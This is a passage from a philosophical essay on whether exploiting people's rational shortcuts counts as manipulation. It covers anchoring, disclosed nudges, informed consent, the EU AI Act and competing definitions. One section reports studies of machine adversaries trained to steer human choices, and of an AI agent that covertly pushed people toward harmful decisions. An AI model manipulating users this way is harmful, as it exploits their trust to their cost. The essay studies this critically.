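The hard part is deciding what she would otherwise have faced. A mortgage is complicated even when an honest bank explains it, and some deadlines are real. A restaurant with two hundred dishes makes choosing harder than one with twenty, but the chef may enjoy variety. If the baseline is the easiest decision that anyone could have offered her, nearly every business fails the test. If it is the easiest that this persuader could reasonably have offered, we need a view about what is reasonable, which we can't get from psychology. It also isn't enough to check whether the persuader made anything harder,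 because persuaders can steer people by making selected facts easier to learn, as the work on optimal nudging showed.

It is uncertain how much rushing people affects their estimates. In one of their anchoring experiments, Lieder and colleagues asked people to predict when a bus would leave. On average, participants moved 50.7 percent of the way from their starting point to the correct time when there was no penalty for delay, and 31.0 percent when they lost 30 of a possible 100 points for each second they took. The experiment had only 24 usable participants. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested whether people with less time stay closer to an anchor. They found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants in total, and they recommend discarding the current version of the adjustment model.

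Time pressure may affect other kinds of decision more. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 99 people had to learn which options paid best. Under time pressure, they repeated past choices more often and paid less attention to how much each option was worth. A firm that wants customers to renew a subscription without comparing alternatives might therefore gain from a short deadline, even if anchoring doesn't depend on time. *Pause before action* proposes a short wait before answering as a remedy. If someone has to wait anyway, thinking during the wait takes no extra time.

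### Inferring the cost of thinking

Both comparisons depend on the time and effort that thinking takes the target, which nobody can observe directly. A persuader could therefore exploit the critics' point that almost any behavior looks optimal under some assumed limit on thinking. A salesman who wore a customer down for three hours could say that refusing him would have been so unpleasant for her that buying was her best option, whether or not she was informed.

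We can infer something about how much effort thinking takes from the target's behavior. If we know that she starts at 120 and that each adjustment removes a fifth of the gap, and we see her make exactly four adjustments, we can infer that the effort of each one matters to her as much as 1.6 to 2.0 units of error. But usually we see only her final estimate, 108.2. She would have reached the same figure with two adjustments that each removed 36 percent of the gap, and stopping at two would be optimal if the effort of each one mattered to her as much as 2.9 to 4.6 units of error. So the same estimate is consistent with thinking taking her little effort or a fair amount.

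The loss of 16.4 doesn't depend on which of these is true. She does the same amount of thinking from 160 as from 120, so the effort of thinking cancels out and we only need to compare the errors. The second comparison is more vulnerable because it requires estimates of her effort both with and without the persuader's interference.

Inferring how much effort thinking takes is even harder when we don't know what people want. A person who makes a hasty choice might find thinking difficult, or she might not care about the outcome. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) describes a way to infer goals and thinking budgets together, by finding those that best explain many people's behavior. A budget is the number of steps a person's reasoning can run for, such as how far ahead she searches in a maze. The method assumes that everyone has the same goal, which is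 reasonable for chess players but much less so for shoppers, who may differ in what they want as well as in how much they think.

In the bus experiment, participants moved only 57.8 percent of the way to the correct time, even when slow answers carried no penalty and errors carried a large one. Part of the shortfall probably arose because nobody could have predicted each bus's delay exactly. Thinking may also have taken effort that the penalties didn't capture, but a researcher who believed the participants were resource-rational could easily be tempted to invent such a burden to explain the result.

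A claim about how much effort thinking takes a person is informative if it predicts something else. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) models how much an ideal but limited agent would think in different conditions. The agent thinks most where rewards are scarce if thinking takes little effort, but most where they are plentiful if it takes a lot. So an estimate of how much effort thinking takes someone in one setting leads to predictions about another, and these can turn out to be false. Inferring from experiments what computations people carry out is not easy, a difficulty noted in the paper.

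This suggests that we should use decisions the persuader had no part in to estimate how hard the target finds it to deliberate or refuse, and keep that estimate fixed when we judge his influence. If the worn-down customer readily refuses other unwanted offers, the salesman can't claim that she finds it unbearable to say no. If he replies that it was unbearable after three hours with him, he admits that he made refusing harder for her.

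Lieder and Griffiths recommend a looser procedure than this. When a model's predictions fail, researchers revise their assumptions about the mind's limits and try again. They may stop even if people's performance is still far from the model's, provided they have made a reasonable attempt to get the limits right. This is a sensible way to study the mind because it allows researchers to conclude that people fall short, but it would work badly in a hearing, where one side would always have a reason to propose another revision.

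If we had good estimates, we could compute the rest. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) sets out causal models of decisions that can include limits on memory and attention as explicit variables. A tester could solve such a model for the target's current policy, solve it again after letting her decision depend on the persuader's method, and then solve it once more with her ordinary costs of thinking. So far the models have only one decision-maker, so the tester would have to treat the persuader as part of the environment, unable to respond to what the target did.

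### Adversaries trained on models of human choice

Researchers have been training machines to find exploitable human policies for some years. In an early example, *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple task. They then trained an adversary, by trial and error, to steer the network's choices. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people. The networks that stood in for people were tiny, with at most ten units.

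In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw after each choice whether it had earned a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, and it aimed to make people prefer one square. The 157 participants chose that square 70 percent of the time. The adversary built up the preference with early rewards, then assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to pick it, so that she never saw them.

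These tactics were specific to people. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, steered the model of human choice to the target only 58 percent of the time.

Another task required people to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could choose only the order of the symbols, and it had no information about how each person was doing. It put more of the rare symbols late in the session, when people tended to make mistakes. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

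The last task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could give some to the adversary. The experimenter tripled whatever she gave, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Another, trained to even out the two sides' earnings, narrowed the gap.

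Dezfouli and colleagues say that exploiting people's habits in this way can lead to irrational choices, and they compare those habits to cognitive biases. But they did not ask whether the habits were resource-rational, and some probably were. When rewards don't depend on predictions of your behavior, it makes sense to repeat actions that have been rewarded. It also makes sense to relax a little during a long, tedious task.

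So these adversaries would mostly pass the current-policy test. The informed-policy test is more revealing in the investment game. A person who knew that the selfish adversary would return nothing in the last round would have kept all 20 units, so anything she handed over then was a loss. A 70 percent preference for one square does not by itself show that anyone lost, because both squares had the same number of rewards available.

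Later work on the same task suggests that people can lose from being steered. In a competition to find the best way to bias choices, organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people. The winner was a simple rule that two neuroscience students had designed by hand. One of them writes in *Behind RaCaS* that they had noticed colleagues becoming absorbed in working out the pattern of rewards. So their rule rewarded the target option at regular intervals, which grew longer as the person kept choosing it, and made the pattern less predictable for a while if she chose something else. People chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, about as often as with the trained adversary. The team's paper, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025), reports that this preference left people relatively worse off. Looking for patterns is usually a good policy,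 but someone who knew that this pattern was designed to steer her would have paid it less attention.

Researchers have since applied the approach to advice from AI systems. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes models that learned how people respond to an AI's explanations of its recommendations. By altering the explanations, the researchers could improve people's decisions in most tasks, but could also make those decisions more biased against a protected group.

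In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people discussed decisions with an AI agent that was either neutral or covertly trying to push them towards a harmful option. In emotional decisions, they shifted towards harmful options in 42.3 percent of cases with the manipulative agent and 12.8 percent with the neutral one. A manipulative agent that also had a set of psychological strategies was no more effective, at 41.5 percent. This comparison isolates the effect of the agent's aims, but it doesn't show what people's informed policies would have been. To estimate those, the researchers would have needed another group who learned the agent's aim before the conversation began.

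## Judging influence by informed consent

On the consent benchmark, an influence is acceptable if the target knows the persuader's method and aim and agrees to them, or would agree if someone told her about them. Otherwise it is manipulation. Whether she agrees is a simpler question than how she would best respond if she knew what the persuader was doing. This test replaces A, so it no longer matters whether the bias the persuader exploited was rational.

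The rug seller fails the test of informed consent. If he had told the buyer that he was about to name a number unconnected with the rug's value in order to raise her estimate, she would presumably have asked him not to.

### What a person agrees to

Sometimes people actually consent to being influenced. A nervous patient might tell her doctor to describe an operation in whatever way will get her to go through with it. More often, a persuader can claim only hypothetical consent. Most workers whose employer automatically enrolls them in a pension plan have never discussed defaults with anyone, but the employer may believe they would approve if he explained the policy.

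Hypothetical consent permits less than actual consent does. You may not take your neighbor's car without asking, even if she would have lent it to you. But hypothetical consent does suggest that an influence fits what the person wants. That may be enough to clear a persuader of manipulation, though it would not be enough to permit surgery.

People can also agree to a general practice without agreeing to each use of it. No poker player would consent to a particular bluff if her opponent explained it first, but she has agreed to play a game that includes bluffing. The bluffer failed the informed-policy test, but he passes this one because she consented to the practice. It is hard to decide how broadly to describe a practice, though. The rug buyer might readily agree to haggle, but not with people whose opening price is thirty times what they will accept, and it isn't obvious which of these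 she must have agreed to for the seller to pass.

The main attraction of the consent benchmark is that it needs no theory of ideal belief. A tester doesn't have to calculate a posterior or estimate how much effort it takes the target to think, and in the simplest cases she can ask the target whether they consent to the influence.

The informed consent standard also explains why the same influence can be fine for one person and manipulative for another. Suppose two gyms text their members every Monday to say that their friends have already booked a class. At one gym, the members asked for these texts because they know they hate being left out. At the other, the manager has noticed this weakness and sends the texts without telling anyone why. Both gyms' texts are true, appeal to the same feeling and get people to the same number of classes. We can't tell the gyms apart if we look only at how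 accurate the members' beliefs are or how well off they end up. But the members who never asked for the texts might well object if they learned why they were getting them.

However, people can object to honest influence too. A smoker may not want her doctor to tell her how many smokers die of lung cancer, and someone who hates to lose an argument may not want to hear a good one. It would be odd to say that the doctor manipulates the smoker by telling her. So the benchmark has to exempt some kinds of influence, such as offering relevant evidence. Its supporters then need to explain what sets those kinds apart, which is what A was supposed to do.

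### Whether it still works and whether she objects

Telling someone about an influence can have two effects, which are easy to confuse. The influence may stop working, and she may object to it. Either can happen without the other:

| | She does not object | She objects |
|---|---|---|
| It still works once she knows | Automatic enrollment in a pension that she is glad to have | A high anchor that she can't shake off |
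| It stops working once she knows | A clock that her husband sets fast at her request, until he tells her by how much | A fake customer review |

The consent benchmark depends on whether the person being influenced objects, but most experiments have measured whether the influence still works. This is largely because of the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote in 2009 that nudges typically "work best in the dark". If he were right, governments would have to choose between nudging openly and nudging effectively. A 2011 House of Lords report made a similar assumption. It preferred that governments tell people directly about a nudge, but accepted that it was enough if a perceptive person could notice it, partly because fuller openness might make the nudge less effective.

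### Experiments on disclosed defaults

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with decisions about end-of-life care. More than 700 people, mostly well educated and about 50 years old on average, filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a form for telling doctors how to treat you if you are too ill to speak for yourself. The form covered five treatments, including feeding tubes and dialysis. For half of the participants, the researchers had already ticked the answers that favored prolonging life, and for the other half, those that favored comfort.

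Some participants learned about the defaults before they started, and others only after they had finished. Everyone then filled in the form again with no option ticked in advance. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| | Comfort default | Prolonging default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
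| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |
| Second form, told before the first | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 points |

Disclosure seems to have weakened the defaults' effect without eliminating it. People who knew about the defaults beforehand also knew that other participants had received the opposite one, so they had little reason to take theirs as advice. The remaining effect is hard to reconcile with Levy's view that defaults work as implicit recommendations. Laziness isn't a good explanation for the second form either, because people had to answer every question afresh.

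The warning was fairly limited, though. It explained what a default was and which answers would be pre-ticked for each group, but not that defaults tend to influence people to choose them.

In a later experiment, *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) warned participants more directly. They gave 498 students €10 each and invited them to donate some of it to a fund that buys up permits to emit carbon. Students with no default donated €1.82 on average, and those with a default of €8 donated €2.95. When a message added that the default might influence their decision, students donated €3.04, and when it said the default was meant to encourage larger donations, they donated €2.92. Those who received both messages donated €2.85.

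So the experiment found no sign that openness weakened the default. But the researchers calculated that they had about a 79 percent chance of detecting a difference of €1.15 between students warned about the influence and students given the default alone, and the default's whole effect was only €1.13. The experiment could have missed a smaller difference, even if the warning removed a good part of the default's effect.

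Combining many studies helps with this problem. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed choices slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. This advantage is doubtful because two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, although a third raised it to 0.40. There was also no difference in the studies that included a group without any nudge. Only two of the 117 effects came from experiments in everyday settings, and 103 involved defaults, so we know little about whether disclosure weakens other kinds of influence.

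In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) reviews much of the same research and agrees that disclosure rarely weakens a nudge. One exception is an experiment in which disclosure reduced the share of people who gave part of a bonus to charity from 62 to 50 percent. He also points out that people don't always take in what they are told. In several studies, about half of the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. In two others, about a third noticed that the researchers had preselected an option, and only about 60 percent noticed when a message pointed it out.

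The participants may also have wanted to please the researchers. In most of these experiments, the researchers set the default themselves, often to get people to answer extra questions without pay. Many participants came from online panels, where they depend on researchers to approve their work. If a persuader has that kind of power over someone, a message that clarifies his wishes could easily make her more compliant.

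### What it means if the effect persists

These results count against Bovens's prediction, at least for defaults, but they don't establish that people consent. Someone may stick with a default after a warning because she likes the outcome, because she didn't understand the warning, or because the decision isn't important enough to her to resist. She may also be unable to undo the effect, as seems to happen with anchoring, where warnings often fail. If the influence worked because she couldn't stop it, having warned her is a poor defense for the persuader.

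The evidence on whether people object is more mixed. In surveys, people generally prefer open interventions to less open ones. But Michaelsen notes that these surveys often compare different kinds of intervention, such as a default with an information campaign, so people may just prefer campaigns. When participants have experienced a default, telling them about it has made little or no difference to whether they find it manipulative. In some studies, however, people thought worse of whoever set the default if they found out about it only afterwards. This may be the closest these experiments come to showing that people withhold their consent.

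A further problem with asking for approval afterwards is that the default may have partly caused the approval. In the experiment on advance directives, more than 75 percent of people said that their general goal was comfort, whichever default they had. Yet the defaults changed which treatments they chose, even on the second form. Perhaps people who knew what they wanted overall had no settled view on feeding tubes, and the default helped them form one.

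The researchers don't rely on consent alone. According to Carnegie Mellon University, David Hagmann, one of Loewenstein's co-authors, said that such nudges avoid ethical concerns only if the default is the best option for the individual.

### The regress objection

Consenting to an influence is itself a decision made by a limited mind, so a persuader can influence it by wording the request favorably, ticking the box in advance or burying the important part on page thirty. The customer who sensibly signed a forty-page phone contract without reading it formally agreed to everything in it. According to *Transparent by choice* (2022), a paper on digital defaults, transparency online currently amounts to filling people's screens with convoluted legal information. If the consent benchmark accepted a click after such information, almost any website could clear itself of manipulation.

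The natural response is to count only valid consent. But many medical ethicists hold that consent is valid only if nobody manipulated the person into giving it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If we combine that view with the benchmark, we get a regress:

1. An influence is manipulation unless the target gives, or would give, valid consent to it.
2. Her consent is valid only if the persuader did not manipulate her into giving it.
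3. So to know whether he manipulated her, we need to know whether his request for consent did.
4. By the first step, that depends on whether she validly consented to the way he made the request, and so on.

Hypothetical consent has the same problem, because whether someone would agree to an influence can depend on how we imagine describing it to her. For example, "we arrange the food to help you eat well" and "we arrange the food to steer you" could describe the same cafeteria.

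Every request has some slant, but that doesn't excuse a persuader for choosing the slant that will get a yes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defense of nudges with an analogy. A man on a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

The regress would end if we could recognize a fair request without asking for consent to it. A fair request might use plain words, leave every box unticked, give people time and check that they have understood. This is workable, but it relies on a standard other than consent for judging influence, at least for requests. Anyone who has such a standard should explain why we shouldn't apply it to the original influence as well.

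### Agreeing to rules in advance

Another reply is that people should consent to general rules when they are calm, not to each influence as they meet it. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to leave him there whatever he says. When he hears the song, he begs them to untie him. They refuse, and most people would say they respected his wishes.

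Agreeing in advance also suits people with limited time, because a general rule can be worth thinking about carefully even when no single request is. Suppose that it takes a shopper $30 worth of effort to work out whether she wants an online store to use defaults on her, and that getting this right is worth $2 to her per purchase. Thinking it through is worthwhile only if she expects to make more than 15 purchases.

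But a general rule has to cover uses she didn't foresee, and a persuader may describe it vaguely, as when a firm asks permission to "personalize your experience". People also change their minds. If a gym member asks for the Monday texts to stop, her gym should not ignore her as Odysseus's crew ignored him. His pleas were caused by the song he was guarding against, while her request may simply reflect a better-informed opinion. We can't tell which of a person's conflicting wishes should count just from which came first.

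Governments face a further difficulty because they would need the consent of millions of people. They could publish the general methods they use or disclose each nudge when people encounter it. US guidelines under President Obama called for publishing the principles behind nudges. But Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, doubt that everyone affected will make the effort to read such explanations. Publishing them lets voters and journalists object to a policy, but people who never saw the explanations haven't actually consented to it.

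Reijula and Hertwig prefer self-nudging, in which a person uses what psychologists know about nudges to rearrange her own surroundings. She might put her medication next to her toothbrush, or leave her credit card at home so that she has to wait before making a large purchase. She needs to know how her surroundings affect her behavior and how to change them. A government can supply that knowledge and leave her to decide whether to use it, much as the goddess Circe did when she warned Odysseus about the Sirens.

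In self-nudging, the persuader and the target are the same person, so the question of consent mostly disappears. The regress is also weaker, because nobody else has to obtain her agreement. It can still return if the expert who advises her recommends only the self-nudges that suit him. The evidence also has gaps. Reijula and Hertwig looked at 14 studies on moving food to change what people eat. Participants in these studies didn't know what the researchers had moved or why it might affect them, so we can't assume that the effects would be the same for people who moved the food themselves.

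Self-nudging is a good alternative to some kinds of manipulation, but it doesn't help us decide what manipulation is. For example, it doesn't help us decide whether the rug seller manipulates a customer who never wanted to be nudged into paying more.

### How European law handles the same problem

The European Union's AI Act comes close to the consent benchmark without adopting it. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The prohibition applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and meets the Act's requirement of significant harm.

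This wording concerns people's ability to decide, not whether they agreed to the technique. Suppose an AI sales assistant announces that it is about to name a misleadingly high price, and the price still skews the customer's judgment of what the product is worth. She has the information but can't use it, so it is unclear whether her decision is informed. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibition associate lawful persuasion with transparency and respect for autonomy, which suggests that disclosure would help a company's defense. But the guidelines aren't binding, and nothing in the article makes disclosure decisive.

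Much of the article's wording comes from a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, so rulings on the directive are a useful guide to how courts may interpret the Act. The most relevant is Compass Banca, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in November 2024. An Italian bank had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The insurance was optional, but according to the Italian competition authority, customers widely believed that they had to take both. The authority wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two contracts (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*). The bank offered other commitments instead, and the authority fined it €4.7 million.

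The directive's test is how a practice affects an average consumer, whom it describes as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". An Italian court asked whether this consumer should have bounded rationality. The Court of Justice kept the definition but said it leaves room for cognitive biases. So a consumer can be as careful as the law expects and still fall for a biased presentation. The ruling comes close to rejecting the idea that if a person responded reasonably, nobody can have distorted her decision. The Court's Advocate General, who advises it on cases, had argued that consumers would not need protection from distorted decisions if they always acted rationally.

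But a risk of bias is not enough to make a practice unfair. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the case, quotes the Court's requirement that the practice be such as to "affect the consent" of a reasonably careful person enough to materially distort her behavior. The Court thus avoids the regress by stipulating whose consent counts. National judges must decide how this imagined person would typically react, but they can do so without statistics. The commentary points out that their decision depends partly on how much protection consumers should have, which psychology alone can't settle.

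The Court also held that offering the two contracts together did not in itself put pressure on customers, although it might mislead them. The bank said it had made clear that the insurance was optional. The Court left the Italian courts to decide whether the practice was unfair. But it noted that loan applicants usually need money, that the contracts were complex, and that customers had little time to consider the offer.

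The seven-day gap would have let customers decide about the insurance more calmly, because they would already have had the loan. The Court ruled that an authority may not impose such a gap on traders in general as a precaution, but may impose one on a particular trader after finding a practice unfair, if no less restrictive remedy would work equally well.

Hinrichs and De Hert think the ruling sets a high threshold for finding a practice unfair because of a bias. They expect courts in different countries to disagree about what counts as proof of distortion, and suggest that a future Digital Fairness Act might give clearer guidance.

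## The view that manipulation depends on the persuader, not on the target's rationality

A court that asks how a reasonably careful consumer would react to a sales practice is still looking at the target, and so is a tester who calculates a posterior, works out an informed policy or asks for consent. The remaining option is to drop A and look at the persuader instead. Then we would not need to know whether anchoring was a good use of the rug buyer's time.

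We already judge lying this way. If a man sends a tourist to the wrong platform, whether he lied depends on what he believed, not on how sensible she was to trust him.

### Gorin's case against claim A

Gorin argues for dropping A by going through the possible meanings of "bypass or subvert" and describing, for each, a manipulator it would not cover.

Manipulating someone does not seem to require bypassing their rational capacities, if bypassing those capacities means not engaging them at all. Gorin imagines a presidential candidate who needs the votes of religious conservatives. The candidate quotes Scripture in support of his policies, although he is very skeptical that God exists. Some voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him. He seems to have manipulated them, but his plan depended on their reasoning to that conclusion.

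On one reading, a persuader subverts someone's reasoning by putting her in a state of mind in which she can't reason properly. Officials do this when they frighten the public before proposing a security bill. So does someone who, halfway to the theater, sets off his friend's compulsion to check the stove so that they miss the play. The doctor who quoted the death rate instead of the survival rate took advantage of a weakness his patient already had, without putting her in such a state, so on this reading he didn't subvert her reasoning.

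Gorin therefore tries a broader reading, on which subverting someone's rational capacities means preventing them from serving their function of helping her achieve her own ends. This reading covers the doctor's case, unless Levy is right that responding to a frame can be rational.

In Gorin's counterexample to this reading, Jacques believes in God and has concluded after long reflection that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James exploits no bias, and Jacques acts consistently with his beliefs and values.

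Someone could reply that reason is supposed to lead people to what they really have reason to do, whatever they believe. Jacques was probably wrong that a life without God isn't worth living, and James exploited that error. Against this reading, Gorin describes a man who plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months and spends the time winning her trust with sensible advice and sound arguments. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the man was manipulating her all along, even though she had good reason to believe everything he told her. Gorin says the same about a candidate who cares only about global warming. She wins office by arguing persuasively for whatever other policies are popular, and then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose.

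These cases are not equally convincing. A defender of A can say that the man with the planned lie was only preparing to manipulate his victim, and that the candidate who quoted Scripture subverted his voters' reasoning by deceiving them. James's case is harder to answer. A philosophy lecturer might put the same arguments to a class that Jacques happens to attend. Jacques could reason in exactly the same way and come to the same end, but nobody would say that the lecturer manipulated him. So if James manipulated Jacques, the difference between the two cases must lie in James.

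A defender of A can still say that James did something wicked but not manipulative, just as someone who denies C says of the rug seller. So Gorin's argument will persuade only people who share his verdicts. For them, the puzzle about rational biases mostly goes away, because if James can manipulate a man who reasons without any bias, the rug seller can manipulate a woman whose only shortcoming is a sensible shortcut.

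### Parmer's grocer

None of Gorin's cases depends on a shortcut that is good for the target to have, but Parmer describes one that does. A grocer who has read some consumer psychology puts high-margin snacks just inside the entrance and low-margin ones by the cash registers. He knows that many customers satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough. Parmer assumes that the high-margin snacks are lower in quality and that prices are about the same. Many customers pick up a snack at the entrance, although in some sense they have more reason to choose one from the registers.

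Each step can be sensible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a customer would get $3 worth of enjoyment from a snack at the entrance and $4 worth from one at the registers. She takes the first because it is good enough and she is busy. At the registers she notices the better one, but walking back to return the first would be $1.50 worth of trouble, so she keeps it. Parmer notes that the layout itself can give customers decisive reason to keep the worse snack once they are holding it. If the grocer had swapped the two displays, she would have followed the same rule and been $1 better off.

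Parmer gives three reasons for thinking that these customers reason well. Satisficing is a good rule for many situations like this one. It also draws on the customer's own view of what matters, since she has to judge whether the snack is good enough for her. And she can set the rule aside if she sees a reason to, for instance if she suspects that whoever arranged the shop did not have her interests in mind. These are Parmer's conditions for a nudge to respect people's self-guidance, meaning their ability to direct their own conduct, and the grocer's display can meet all of them.

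Yet Parmer thinks the grocer manipulates his customers, and does so through their self-guidance. The grocer needs them to assess the snack competently and act on their assessment. Parmer says this gives the grocer substantial control over them, even though anyone can walk past the display. He argues that the grocer has no resistance to overcome, because the customers have no interest in resisting.

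Parmer considers whether self-guidance might require more than good reasoning. Some philosophers say that a motive is a person's own only if it comes from something she cares about, or only if she would not reject it on reflection. But the grocer's display works better when the shopper's motive passes these tests, because she is less likely to interrupt it. Parmer concludes that the grocer leaves her self-guidance intact and undermines her autonomy in some other respect. He doesn't say which, so his explanation of what the grocer does to her is incomplete.

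This is probably the closest published case to the puzzle. The target uses a shortcut that suits her limits, and the persuader arranges for it to work in his favor. Parmer points out that this can't be manipulation on theories that say manipulation bypasses or impedes rational decision-making. Unlike the rug seller's case, it involves a rule for choosing (satisficing) rather than a bias in estimating, so the customer need not believe anything false. Parmer also assumes that satisficing is a good rule here, without working out whether a longer search would have been worth the effort.

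### Failing to track reasons

If the fault lies with the persuader, we need to know what it is. Gorin's answer is that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. Cohen quotes a definition that Gorin published in 2018, on which a persuader manipulates someone into doing something if he influences her deliberately, without coercing her, and meets one of these conditions:

1. He believes that she lacks sufficient reason to do it.
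2. He believes that she has sufficient reason, but her reason is not what motivates him.
3. Her reason does motivate him, but he deliberately gets her to act on a different one.
4. He exploits a means of influence that does not reliably track reasons.

The rug seller meets condition 1 because he knows that the rug is worth $100 and that the buyer has no good reason to offer more. The grocer is thinking of his profits, so he meets condition 2 if he thinks a snack's being good enough is sufficient reason to buy it. Neither verdict depends on how well the targets reasoned.

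Condition 4 is less clear-cut. A good shortcut is worth having because it usually tracks reasons. Asking prices are generally some evidence of value, so "naming an asking price" is a fairly reliable means of influence, while "naming a price chosen without regard to the rug" is not. If we pick the narrower description because it captures how the seller chose his number, we are again judging him rather than the buyer's shortcut.

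### Trickery and mistakes

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. Klenk explains in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the relevant norms are the ones the persuader accepts for the target. The persuader can therefore be trying to lead the target astray even if she responds as she should. The rug seller tried to make his customer overestimate the rug's value, so he manipulated her whether or not her anchoring was rational.

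But the rationality of a bias can matter indirectly, through what the persuader thinks about it. If a grocer believed that his customers were choosing exactly as busy people should, he would not be trying to make them fall short of anything. Noggle might still consider him manipulative, since he has argued that drawing attention to a fact that is irrelevant to a choice is a form of trickery, even in a cafeteria that promotes healthy food. Cohen disagrees about the cafeteria, and his argument is essentially B. He argues that creatures with limited attention have to focus on what is most noticeable, and that satisficing can be rational during a short lunch break.

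The trickery account also makes it harder to count well-meaning persuaders as manipulators. The friend who asked a buyer whether she would pay $20 for an overvalued rug was trying to bring her estimate closer to the truth, so he probably wasn't trying to trick her. Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks this paternalistic kind of manipulation, in which the persuader tries to get the target to do something he believes she has good reason to do. His example is a doctor who words the options so that a severely depressed patient makes the choice that fits her own considered judgment. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her patient, but he doesn't think she does anything wrong.

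Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, defends his Mistake Account, on which all ordinary manipulation works by inducing the target to make a mistake, sometimes by exploiting a cognitive bias. This brings him closer to A than the other writers discussed here, but "mistake" is ambiguous in the same way as "rationality". The rug buyer was mistaken about the rug's value, but if more thought wasn't worth the effort, she made no mistake in deciding when to stop thinking. If a false estimate is enough, the seller induced a mistake whether or not her bias was rational. If only errors of reasoning count, it matters again whether the bias was rational. The grocer's customer is even harder to fit into the account, because she took the worse snack without judging it to be the best.

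### Not caring whether the target sees reasons

Klenk rejects the trickery account because some manipulators do not try to make anyone fall short. One example is a husband who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has cooked. Another is a politician who does not care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it because that will get her elected. The voters respond to the arguments as they should, and she is happy for them to do so.

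According to Klenk, manipulators all fail to choose their method for its ability to reveal reasons to the target, which means helping her to recognize the reasons she has and act on them. To test for this, we can ask whether the persuader would have chosen another method if this one had not revealed reasons. The politician would have kept any argument that won votes. The rug seller's number revealed nothing about the rug, and he used it anyway. The friend with the $20 question also counts as a manipulator, despite his good intentions, and so, apparently, does the prosecutor who designed his investigation to win convictions.

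On this account, it does not matter whether the target's bias was rational. A method can reveal reasons without being an argument, since Klenk allows that a picture or a display of emotion may help someone see them.

His definition has a flaw, though. He adds a second requirement, that the method would in fact reveal reasons to the target, and he counts anyone who violates either requirement as a manipulator. Taken literally, this means that a sincere teacher whose explanation happens to confuse a student is a manipulator. Asking only why the teacher chose that explanation would fit his theory better.

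### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities. A vulnerability need not be irrational, since a habit of trusting shop displays can be worth having and still leave someone open to exploitation. Their test is whether the target is aware of the influence or could easily become aware of it.

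It is hard to say what the persuader has to hide. In his paper on generative AI, Klenk lists the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and how the message was produced as possibilities. If it were the last, any influence from an AI system that wasn't labelled as AI would be manipulative. The rug buyer heard the price and presumably knew that the seller wanted her to pay more. She probably didn't know that a number she disbelieved would still raise her estimate. So the seller manipulated her if hiding the mechanism is enough, but not if he had to hide his aim. Likewise, shoppers can see the grocer's display but not his reason for arranging it that way.

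### Doing without a definition

Cohen thinks all of these accounts fail as definitions. In one of his counterexamples, a shrewd beggar follows a family until they enter a shop that sells expensive chocolates, then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity and wants to set a good example for his children, so he acts on his own values when he gives. Cohen thinks the beggar manipulated the father without leading him astray.

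His book *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* proposes an alternative. In one of its chapters, *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025), he argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are too entangled for us to define manipulation by contrasting them. On his account, we call an influence manipulation when we see the persuader as operating the target like a machine. Another chapter, *Manipulation: The Anatomy* (2025), lists ten criteria that contribute to this impression, including the persuader's intention, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, lack of transparency, making the target a pawn in a larger plan, and bypassing or subverting her rational control. None is necessary, but the more of them an influence meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation.

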